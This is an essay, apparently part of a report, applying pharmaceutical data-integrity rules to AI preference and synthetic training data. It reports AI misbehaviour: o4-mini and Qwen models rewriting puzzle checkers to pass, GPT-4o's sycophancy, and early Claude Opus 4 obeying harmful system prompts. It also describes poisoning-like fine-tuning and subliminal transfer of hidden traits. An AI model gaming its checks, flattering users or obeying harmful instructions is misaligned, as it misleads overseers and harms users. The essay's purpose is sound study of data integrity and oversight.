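Even faithfulness is harder to ensure than it seems, because raters are unlikely to notice when the software records their choice incorrectly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared AI responses and explained each choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of those trials. One had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

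The explanation page did not show both responses side by side, which made the swap harder to spot, and some people may have noticed it without objecting. Still, the result weakens the case for treating a written reason as proof of a careful choice. It also means a vendor could not find swapped labels just by asking raters about them. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. Developers could look for such bugs by sending known clicks through the system and checking the output.

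### How often raters agree

Preference labels usually have no true value to compare with, so developers have measured how often people agree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters comparing two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not been screened the same way. The figure of about 63% from Bai and colleagues measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, so it is not directly comparable.

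Recent figures are mostly lower. For *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and they agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people chose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% by chance. A random pair of the three would agree about 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The tasks and answer options differ, so the lower figures do not show that raters have become worse.

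Agreement rates also depend on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement about overall preference presumably came from raters weighing helpfulness and safety differently.

An agreement rate cannot show why people disagree. Suppose that 84% of the labels on every pair favour response A. Two labels picked at random will then match

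0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73

of the time, which is about the InstructGPT rate. Perhaps everyone really prefers A and each rater makes a mistake 16% of the time. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes and 16% of raters sincerely prefer B.

The same arithmetic explains why an automated judge in *ReFigBench* matched individual human choices 72.4% of the time, more often than the humans matched each other. If 72% of people favour the more popular response in each pair, a judge that always picks that response will match 72% of labels, while two people will match each other only 60% of the time. The judge could therefore get its score by picking the more popular response, without detecting anything the raters missed.

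### Disagreement as error and as information

Developers who treat disagreement as error try to remove it by collecting several labels and keeping the most common one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This could have happened because voting filtered out independent mistakes, since three people seldom make the same one. But agreement would also have risen if nobody had made a mistake and the researchers shared the majority's taste.

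Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement between raters reflects differences in what people want. They studied the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which only combined labels had been public before. Excluding pairs where nobody had a strong preference, raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They also read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Response length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in a response, which some raters may have missed, were a likely cause in 14% and 24%, respectively.

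In one pair that raters disagreed on, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other 53, and a sensible person could prefer either. Yet reward models trained in the usual way predicted about as clear a winner for disputed pairs as for pairs that raters agreed on. Training on every label instead of the majority's choice did not solve this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, so it can represent disagreement among raters.

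Their view seems right for most of these disputed pairs, and it fits Yeh and colleagues' finding that clear mistakes explain very little of the disagreement. But much of the information is about taste in length and layout, which has little to do with moral values. Disputes about refusals are more relevant to those values. In another MultiPref pair, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response lists some while the other says there are none.

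A third possibility is that the rater has no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in another 14. For example, one participant scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

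A developer could partly separate these causes by showing raters a few pairs twice and letting them answer "no preference" or "both are bad". Repeating pairs would not reveal that raters interpret "helpful" differently, because a rater who always takes it to mean "comforting" can answer consistently and still disagree with one who takes it to mean "informative".

### Random errors and shared bias

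Random mistakes do less damage than shared ones, as the example of raters who consult the same chatbot showed. Suppose that 90% of raters would prefer A after careful thought, but that 20% of the labels flip at random. The share for A becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the gap between the two reward scores falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. Collecting more labels does not restore the gap, but a developer that knows the flip rate can work backwards:

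(0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9

Random flips also cannot make B the winner unless they affect more than half the labels.

Now suppose that no labels flip, but B flatters the user and all the raters have a weakness for flattery, worth 1.15 points of reward. The gap is again 1.05 and the share for A is again 74%, so the developer cannot tell from this pair which problem it has. The difference appears on closer pairs:

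| Would prefer A after careful thought | Share for A with 20% random flips | Share for A with a shared bias of 1.15 towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 74% |
| 75% | 65% | 49% |
| 60% | 56% | 32% |

When raters share the bias, the reward model learns to score the flattering response higher in the lower two rows. Raters who share a bias also tend to agree with each other, so a developer that selects raters for high agreement could make the problem worse.

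*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that stressful working conditions could push many raters' labels in the same direction, but does not test this. There is better evidence that inconsistent raters tend to err in one direction. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer that assumed inconsistent annotators' errors would cancel out would therefore end up with a more permissive standard. It is still unknown whether removing these annotators produces a better reward model.

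Real errors can also be worse than random ones even when they aren't biased in any particular direction. Wu trained two small reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing labels at random halved the average gap between chosen and rejected responses once about 16% were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. When Wu instead reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the models learned almost nothing useful, but reversing them on the clearest 30% did little harm. Careless raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so the 20% calculation above may be too optimistic.

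The usual test measures the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the preferred response. It would be unlikely to reveal that 10% of labels had been reversed at random, because reversing them lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points.

### How approval made GPT-4o flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning its responses were too focused on pleasing people. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

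OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account establishes how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks alone.

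The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

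Neither account suggests that anyone faked a thumbs-up, so the clicks were presumably faithful records of what people liked. An auditor checking them against ALCOA would have had no reason to object. OpenAI's mistake was to reward the model for approval without enough protection against responses that people like but shouldn't get. The testers' unease was better evidence, although nobody could quantify it.

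Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strictness of the penalty for changing the model, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model is equally likely to agree or to correct it. If raters prefer agreement by 60 to 40, the reward gap is 0.405. With β at 0.2, the odds of agreeing rise from 1 to

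exp(0.405 / 0.2) = 7.6

and the model now agrees 88% of the time. A stricter penalty would reduce this effect, but it would also limit whatever good the training does.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring response from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so optimising for human preferences does not always produce sycophancy.

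They also suggest that the bias may be stronger when raters write their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief in the prompt will tend to reward agreement with it. Nobody has shown this yet, but a developer who recorded who wrote each prompt could test it later.

### The comparison with pain scores

Preferences need careful records even though they have no true value to check against. Drug researchers already handle subjective data this way under ALCOA. In a painkiller trial, a patient might rate their pain from 0 to 10 in a diary. No instrument can check the number, but the researchers still need to know which patient made the entry and when, and they may not tidy it up afterwards.

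This is a convincing argument for faithful records, but patients know their own pain better than anyone else does, so their answers need little more than attention and honesty to be accurate. A rater usually has to judge something outside their own experience, such as whether a medical claim is true or whether a reply would help a stranger, and can be wrong even when they are honest and attentive.

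Trials also have protections that do not depend on the accuracy of any one score. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo and, where they can, hide which one each patient gets. If everybody overstates their pain by one point, both groups' averages rise by one point and the difference between them stays the same. Developers can use part of this method by randomising the order of responses and hiding which model wrote them. But they can't hide flattery from a rater who has to read it, so a rater's weakness for flattery biases the comparison towards the more flattering response.

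Researchers test a painkiller for side effects as well as pain relief, and a drug that relieves pain but damages the liver may never reach the market. OpenAI had no equivalent check for sycophancy in April 2025. It has since committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when users like the model.

### Whose values count

Raters make judgments on behalf of other people, so it matters who they are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts who labelled MultiPref. Two people from each group judged every pair. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, counting ties as a possible verdict. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rate is probably higher for harder pairs.

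The choice of raters can matter even though both groups' labels put the six models in the same order overall. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank. Reward models also learn from individual labels, where the differences between the groups do not average out in the same way. A developer should probably trust the experts on a question about drug doses, but it is less obvious that expertise should count for more in judging a message of condolence.

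OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gives an unusually candid account of whose preferences its model was aligned to, in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had been admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater label most comparisons, so its data could not show where others would have disagreed. Chalkidis finds that developers often leave unclear who chose a model's goals. They all want models to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but rarely explain which goal should take priority when these conflict.

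Recruiting a wider range of raters does not help much if the responses they compare are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that reflected different values, then had 21 models answer the same prompts. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers almost all favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

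A grieving user might want a reply that mentions their faith. If all the options are secular, a rater who shares that wish can only pick the least bad one, and the label will accurately record a choice among responses the rater did not want. An easy partial solution is to ask a model to write several responses that represent diverse values, instead of sampling each one separately. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this with sets of four, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

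After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control. Giving users control is a reasonable way to handle differences over length or tone. It works less well for flattery, because the people who reward it most would get more of it, or for dangerous requests, because the answer affects people other than the user. In those cases somebody has to decide whose judgment to follow. Record-keeping rules can't replace that decision, but good records would let an outsider find out whose preferences the model learned.

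## Complete: omitted, filtered and repeated data

Preference data can be misleading even when every label is accurate, because someone may have removed the labels that conflicted with the rest. Drug regulators guard against this by requiring firms to keep complete data, including failed and suspect results. AI developers cannot simply copy this rule, because they routinely discard much of the data they collect, and this often works well.

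### Testing until a batch passes

Suppose a batch of tablets is so poor that it has only a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the laboratory tests it five times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83

A firm that retested a failed batch until it passed, and kept only the passing result, could sell the batch with a clean record. FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. In *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), FDA tells firms to set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and not to change it based on the results. If the laboratory finds that a mistake caused the failure, it can use the retest result instead, but must keep the failed result with an explanation. If it finds no mistake, the quality unit must consider the failed result when deciding whether to release the batch.

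A firm can sometimes release a batch that has failed one test. In the FDA's example, the tablets must contain 90 to 110% of the stated dose. The first test gives 89.5%, and seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%. The firm may release the batch if a full investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or the factory. Seven passes are convincing because a batch with a 30% chance of passing each test would pass all seven only about 0.02% of the time (0.3^7). A firm that stopped retesting at the first pass would not have this assurance.

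The landmark ruling is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, decided in 1993 by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. Barr made 60 generic drug products, and FDA inspectors had criticised its testing for years. When a chemical test failed and the laboratory could not explain why, two other analysts retested the sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results also passed. The court ruled that Barr could not rely on this formula, because the number of retests needed depends on the history of the product and the batch. It also found that Barr had released batches based on "selective data".

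Barr tested ten tablets from a batch of aspirin with codeine, and one contained only 64.8% of the stated codeine, below the 75% minimum for any tablet. Barr then tested 50 more, all of which passed, and sold the batch. The court ordered a recall because nothing suggested that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative.

FDA lost on some points. It had argued that one unexplained failure should condemn a batch, a position the court called extreme. The judge also declined to shut Barr down, but ordered it to stop distributing 24 products until it showed its manufacturing processes worked. FDA sent its district offices a summary of the ruling and wrote parts of it into its guide for laboratory inspectors, according to the Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

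### What counts as the same offence in AI training

A training example is in some ways more like an ingredient than a test result. A drug firm can refuse a contaminated ingredient, and a developer needn't train on garbled text just to keep the data complete. But the choice of examples can change a model even when every example is harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 examples that would have looked ordinary to an auditor, mostly lists and maths questions. They picked these examples because training on them would push the model in the same direction as harmful ones. Attacks meant to make the model misbehave then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

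Developers discard data or results in at least three ways, which need different records:

| Practice | Closest drug practice | What the developer should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering by a rule fixed in advance | Refusing an ingredient that fails its specification | The rule, its version and the number of examples it removed |
| Choosing a filter after seeing results | Choosing which test results to count after reading them | Every filter tried, with its results |
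| Retraining until a safety test passes | Reworking a batch and testing it again | Every version tested, with its results |

### Filtering by a fixed rule

Fixed filtering rules are common and mostly uncontroversial. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on the model of that name, describes filtering out endless repetition, harmful content, personal information and unnatural mixing of languages, which left 871,000 fine-tuning examples. Stricter filtering can also make a model more capable. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on another model, compares a broadly filtered set of about 1.83 million examples with a strictly filtered one of 1.15 million. The smaller set raised the average score on six benchmarks from 68.0 to 68.8, although the score on one maths test fell by about two points.

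A filtering rule can still remove the wrong things. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, each with a checking program that o4-mini could edit. When it could not solve a puzzle, it occasionally rewrote the checker to approve anything. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept, or roughly 190, were cheats, and the rule presumably also threw out some honest attempts that failed.

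They then fine-tuned several models on the filtered data and trained them on new puzzles with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was fine-tuned first, it ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, always by tampering with the checker. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, hardly cheated at all. The models that did learn to cheat had almost never cheated right after fine-tuning, so a test at that stage would have missed the problem.

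A record of the rule and its removals would have shown a reviewer that the only check was whether the program reported a pass. The record alone would not have exposed these cheats, because the rule kept those examples, but the reviewer could then have recalculated a sample of the answers.

Other filters are designed to improve safety. Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, by removing the 20% whose estimated gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's internal settings. The filtering cut the success of one automated attack by up to 22% and mostly preserved the models' abilities. It also worked better than asking a language model to pick out the unsafe examples.

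The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems. A reviewer reading one would see no reason to reject it, so the record would need to include the example's score and the method used to calculate it. The reason for removing an example may also apply to only some models. *DataShield* (2026), which tested a similar 20% filter, found that training on the full Alpaca dataset severely weakened the safety of Qwen2.5 but had no obvious effect on that of Llama 3.

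### Choosing the filter after seeing the results

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. The most consistent method used a committee of six reward models and removed a pair when most of them disagreed with its label. Reversing doubtful labels usually worked less well. On a safety dataset, a separate reward model gave the trained model an average score of 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 after the disputed pairs were removed and 3.2 after their labels were reversed. The committee and the separate reward model may share some preferences, which would inflate the method's score, but the large drop after reversal suggests that many of the original labels were correct.

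Some of the methods need a person to decide how much data to remove. Yeh and Li tried 10, 20, 30 and 40% and used the best result in their main comparison. They also published all four, including these for one method on the UltraFeedback dataset:

| Pairs removed | Answers judged at least as good as the uncleaned model's | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.11 |
| 10% | 58% | 3.99 |
| 20% | 68% | 3.89 |
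| 30% | 61.5% | 3.84 |
| 40% | 62% | 3.73 |

Removing 20% looks best on the first measure, but every amount of cleaning made the model worse on the second. A developer who chose the measure after seeing this table could support either conclusion. The first measure also used only 200 prompts, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points and the peak at 20% could be luck. Picking the best of several noisy results has the same flaw as retesting a batch until it passes.

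Trying several filters is still a sensible way to find a good one. Yeh and Li showed the weaker results beside the best, in line with the drug rules. They also point out that nobody can count how many good pairs a filter removed by mistake without a true answer for each pair. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep the rejected pairs, so they can recheck them if a better test becomes available.

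### Retraining until a safety test passes

Unlike retesting a tablet, retraining a model changes it, so a pass after a failure may reflect a real repair. Drug firms can also rework a faulty batch, provided that it then meets the specification. But the court in the Barr case warned that a frequent need to remix ingredients is a sign that the process does not work and casts doubt even on the batches that passed. Similarly, a developer who needs twenty attempts to get a safe model should doubt whether the twentieth is safe.

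The best-documented AI counterpart is in rankings of model quality. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, which could put a weaker family of models above a stronger one that had submitted only one version. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 this way before one release.

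Versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so these attempts are not independent, although the 83% calculation assumed they were. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions could be equivalent to as few as 5 independent attempts or as many as 19, depending on how similar the versions are. An outsider who sees only the winning version cannot work out the number of attempts or how similar they were.

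Another problem with safety tests is that a developer can train towards them, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close copies of its blackmail test. A developer could number every version it tests, keep all the results, and hold back a set of new prompts to use once, on the version it intends to release. If five equally poor versions each had a 30% chance of passing, at least one would probably pass the familiar test, but that version would still have only a 30% chance of passing the new one.

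### The dataset that Anthropic forgot

Developers can also leave data out by accident. In tests in 2025, Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 would obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users arrive. In a simulated environment, a version told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, early versions were told to help sell sham medical products and complied in almost every case.

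The model's system card, Anthropic's published safety report, says the company mistakenly omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the tests, wrote that a colleague pointed out the gap on Slack. The cause was at least partly a typo in a configuration file.

Anthropic does not think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to fix the behaviour. The final model returned to the much lower compliance rate of earlier Claude models on the sham medicine test. The case is good evidence that a missing dataset can go unnoticed until a model misbehaves, but it does not show how much of the misbehaviour the missing data caused.

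A simple reconciliation would have caught the mistake before training finished. When a drug laboratory issues numbered blank forms, FDA recommends accounting for every form at the end and keeping spoiled ones with a written reason for replacing them. A developer could likewise list each dataset it intends to use and the number of examples in it, then compare the list with what the training software read. If the list had 20,000 examples with harmful system prompts and the software had read none, the run would stop until somebody explained the difference. The list has to be made separately from the configuration file that controls training, because otherwise a typo in that file would remove the dataset from both and the totals would match.

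A developer also needs to check that each record has all its parts, because counting datasets would not catch every omission. The same system card describes about 150,000 transcripts from one of Anthropic's experiments that got into Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without their system prompts, which had explained that the setting was fictional. An early version of the model then sometimes spoke as if it really worked with Jones Foods, a chicken company in the experiment. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts affected the model's behaviour more broadly. A reconciliation could have found all 150,000 transcripts present without detecting that their system prompts were missing.

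### Would complete records stall research?

A researcher may try dozens of filters in a week and abandon most of them within an hour. If they had to justify every rejected example in writing, they might try fewer filters. The drug industry had the same worry after the Barr ruling. Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warned that if inspectors applied the ruling too rigidly, firms might "back off" from extra tests that the rules did not require, according to the Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*. Similarly, a developer that feared its own safety results could stop looking for problems, which would be worse than poor record-keeping.

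Storage is a weak objection to keeping rejected examples. The 871,000 examples behind Step 3.5 Flash contain 7.23 billion tokens, or 29 gigabytes at about four bytes per token, and an equal number of rejected examples would fit on a cheap memory stick. If rejected examples contain personal information, the developer could keep just a count and the reason for removal. Writing justifications takes more effort, but one written rule can justify a million automatic removals. Only examples that a person removes by hand need individual reasons.

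Drug firms can also treat different kinds of laboratory work differently. FDA's requirements for keeping original records cover data that a firm generates to meet a manufacturing rule, such as results from the tests that decide whether it can sell a batch. Once a firm rejects a batch, FDA sets no limit on further tests to find out what went wrong. An AI developer could similarly let researchers experiment freely but apply the full rules to the data and tests behind a model it plans to release.

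Researchers could abuse this distinction by calling a release test exploratory until it gives the result they want. The FDA has caught drug firms doing this with trial injections of real samples. For AI, any run of a release test on a candidate model should therefore count, whatever the researcher calls it.

Experiments are harder to handle when they work so well that the developer decides to release the result. The Barr ruling suggests how to handle this, because it requires a firm that relies on past batches to prove its process to include every batch from the period or explain the gap. A developer could do the same only if its software had automatically saved the filters, counts and test scores from the earlier experiments. Researchers would have to justify any of this only if the model became a candidate for release.

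## Synthetic data: what to record when a model writes or judges the examples

When a model writes training examples, the software that runs it can log every draft, score and rejection automatically, so complete records should be easy to keep. But people may never read most of the examples, and two lines of experiments suggest that reading them would not always reveal what a model would learn from them.

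### How a model writes and judges the data

In 2022 Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced those labels with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. They first used the principles to produce examples for fine-tuning:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
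2. The software draws a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm, and now advises against hacking.
4. The software repeats the criticism and rewriting, drawing a principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the prompt paired with each revision.

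The training pairs leave out the first answer, the criticisms and the principles. Anthropic used 182,831 prompts, most of which a model had also written, and the process produced about 731,000 revisions, or about four per prompt.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, even though they look like explanations of the revisions. The revisions were still generally less harmful, and skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference for large models. An auditor should therefore be as cautious about a model's criticism as about a rater's written reason.

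Anthropic then used the principles to produce comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another model judged them against a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic rescaled the judge's probabilities for the two responses to add up to one, so 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.75 and 0.25. It then trained the reward model on 182,831 of these labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

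When the judge reasoned in writing first, it usually named a winner before giving its verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 implies a gap of 4.6 between the two scores, and 0.6 implies a gap of 0.41. If the file contained only the 0.6, nobody could tell whether the judge had been nearly certain or had only slightly preferred the winner.

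A developer can change the data a model writes or judges by changing a sentence in the principles the model follows. Some of Anthropic's models became preachy after too much training and told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles seemed to help. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value.

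By 2026 developers were also training models on synthetic documents about good conduct, such as those that reduced blackmail in tests by Kutasov and colleagues. A developer gives one model a description of the character it wants, asks for essays or stories that fit it, and trains another model to predict the text. A story about a kind robot has no label and may have no instruction, so the developer has to record separately what the story was meant to teach.

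### The author and the original of a synthetic example

PIC/S allows a computer system to be the author of a record, but a model's name is not enough to identify the author of a training example. The same model writes different data under different instructions, as Kutasov and colleagues found with the line they deleted before training. The record should name the exact model version, the full prompt and the person who approved the pipeline (the sequence of prompts, models and filters that produced the data). An inspector needs someone who can explain the choices and answer for them.

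For the revised wifi answer, the five ALCOA terms might require the following:

| Term | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The model version, the principle drawn, any sample answers in the prompt, and who approved the pipeline |
| Legible | What each field means, such as whether a 0.6 is the judge's own probability or an adjusted one |
| Contemporaneous | The time of each draft, criticism and revision, logged as the model produced it |
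| Original | Every raw output before filtering or editing, with the settings that produced it |
| Accurate | Whether the revision follows the principle, from checks on a sample |

Keeping the prompt and settings is no substitute for keeping the output, which may be impossible to reproduce. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Anthropic used a temperature of 1, so the same prompt would usually give a different answer each time. The model may also become unavailable. When van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría tried to repeat a well-known experiment for *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), OpenAI no longer offered the fine-tuning service that the original researchers had used.

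Accuracy is easier to check here in some ways than with human raters. The software can record which principle it drew for each answer, so a reviewer can compare the answer with the principle directly. That comparison doesn't show whether the principle was a good one, and Anthropic's researchers said they had chosen theirs in a fairly ad hoc way.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The experiment that van der Weijden and colleagues repeated was on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the lists for any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what was left. According to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the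 student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers that had learned to misbehave broadly also passed that on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic finding on smaller models that anyone can download. In the strongest case, a Qwen2.5-7B student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that had been told to love Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

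They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Its score of 0.53 means that, given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person reading the lists would presumably do no better. The developer might still detect a difference that small across thousands of lists, but only by comparing them with clean lists from the same model, and would not learn from it what the trait was.

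Developers rarely train chatbots on random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrasing, which is closer to normal practice. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 plain sentences on subjects such as microscopes. Another model checked each paraphrase against the original, and the researchers discarded any that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the rest preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11 points for eagles but only two to four points for three other animals, and the result for owls could have been chance.

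They then gave the teacher sentences that insulted dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies". The students' preference for dolphins rose by 18 points, although anyone who read that dataset would have expected it to fall.

The effect has limits. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none of it in a third model, Ministral 8B, and Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after learning from teachers that preferred them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, link the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under its training prompt but in 12.9%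 with no prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact, which seems fair for the open models they tested. They could not check whether the results on GPT models have the same cause, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Subliminal learning also usually requires the teacher and student models to start training from the same base model, although researchers have reported some transfer between different models through ordinary text.

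### A trait that lasts ten generations

A model trained on another model's output may later write training data itself. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through three chains of models trained this way. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen on text about owls and had it write number lists. They trained a fresh copy on those lists, had that copy write new lists, and continued for ten generations, so only the first model was trained on text about owls.

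When the researchers asked the models to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Two of the three chains began with teachers that the researchers had picked because most of their lists passed the filter, so 21.1% is not an estimate for a typical chain.

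Removing the default system prompt cut the tenth generation's rate to zero, but the trait remained. The models' internal activity still shifted in the owl direction on every question. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's shift to the original Qwen, the original model began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

Repeated training on model output can also cause model collapse, in which output loses quality and variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this from subliminal learning because collapse needs no outside influence on the teacher and makes the model worse, whereas a trait inherited through subliminal learning may be harmless. Chance alone can remove rare material. If 2% of a model's answers to a question express a minority view, a random sample of 100 answers has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of missing that view entirely,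 and a new model trained only on such a sample would be unlikely to express it.

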